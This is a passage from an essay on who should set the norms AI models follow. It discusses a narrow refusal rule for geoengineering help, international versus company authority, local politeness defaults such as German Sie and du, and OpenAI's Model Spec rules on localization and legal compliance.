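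Refusal still has drawbacks, because people in very hot places might benefit from cooling and a broad ban could obstruct research. So the rule should cover only practical help with a release, leaving the model free to explain the science and the arguments on both sides. The rule should also have a review date, because if governments agreed on a properly supervised programme, there would be little reason for the model to keep refusing to help with it.

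An AI company has no special claim to make this decision for the world. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* accuses AI labs of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States how they want AI governed. The most popular model combined safety goals, government authority and international collaboration, and the least popular combined innovation, private authority and national solutions. People in four countries can't authorise a rule for everyone else, but their answers suggest that an international agreement would have more support than a company's own policy.

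Such an agreement would also strengthen the federal view. If governments negotiated a common rule and each accepted limits in return for a vote, they would have a promise to keep, and perhaps a reason for equal votes. Until then, a company has to choose a default, because its model will get the request anyway. It can publish the default and its reasons, consult a representative sample of the people affected, and let outsiders challenge the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses work that argues democratic control of AI needs continuing oversight and representation as well as a way to add up feedback. Consultation would still leave the company with the final say, so it should count as temporary.

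### A norm of politeness

Suppose a developer must decide whether a chatbot should address German speakers with the formal *Sie* or the informal *du*. Brazilians have no reason to vote on this. Austrians and Germans may have different habits, and since Germany has roughly nine times as many people as Austria, a pooled count of German speakers would nearly always give Austrians the form Germans prefer. One vote for each country would instead let Austria and Switzerland overrule Germany. The model can avoid both results by using one form in Vienna and another in Berlin.

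This case fits the part of the federal view that supports self-rule. Speakers of a language know its manners better than outsiders do, and a local default saves each user from having to explain them. The community doesn't need an equal vote in any global decision, and its members don't have to agree with each other. Younger Berliners may prefer *du* while their parents prefer *Sie*. The developer can set the default by surveying a representative sample of local speakers, and users can then change it. A dissenter who can do that in a few seconds is much better off than one who can escape a local majority only by moving.

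Local defaults are harder to justify when they affect someone else. If a user asks for a letter to an elderly client in Seoul, the client's expectations matter as well as the user's, and a good assistant would at least mention them. Politeness can also conflict with more important things. Steingrüber and Baum observe that some people put politeness before moral reasons, while others think morality always comes first. A model may follow a community's manners when telling someone that a medicine is dangerous, but those manners aren't a good reason to withhold the warning.

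OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows local adaptation of the company's own products, such as ChatGPT, to change behaviour that it treats as a guideline, but not to override anything ranked higher. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says that these rules apply everywhere the company deploys its models. This lets manners vary while protecting people from a local majority, provided that OpenAI has ranked the right rules above guidelines.

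The restriction has an exception for legal compliance. Thailand punishes insults to its king with prison, so the government partly decides what a model may politely say about him. A company may have to follow such a law to operate there. But it shouldn't describe the result as Thai culture, since the law also binds Thais who disagree with it and may stop them from saying so in a survey. The *Model Spec* commits OpenAI to telling people when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local law. A Thai user would then at least know that the state, rather than local manners, had limited the answer.
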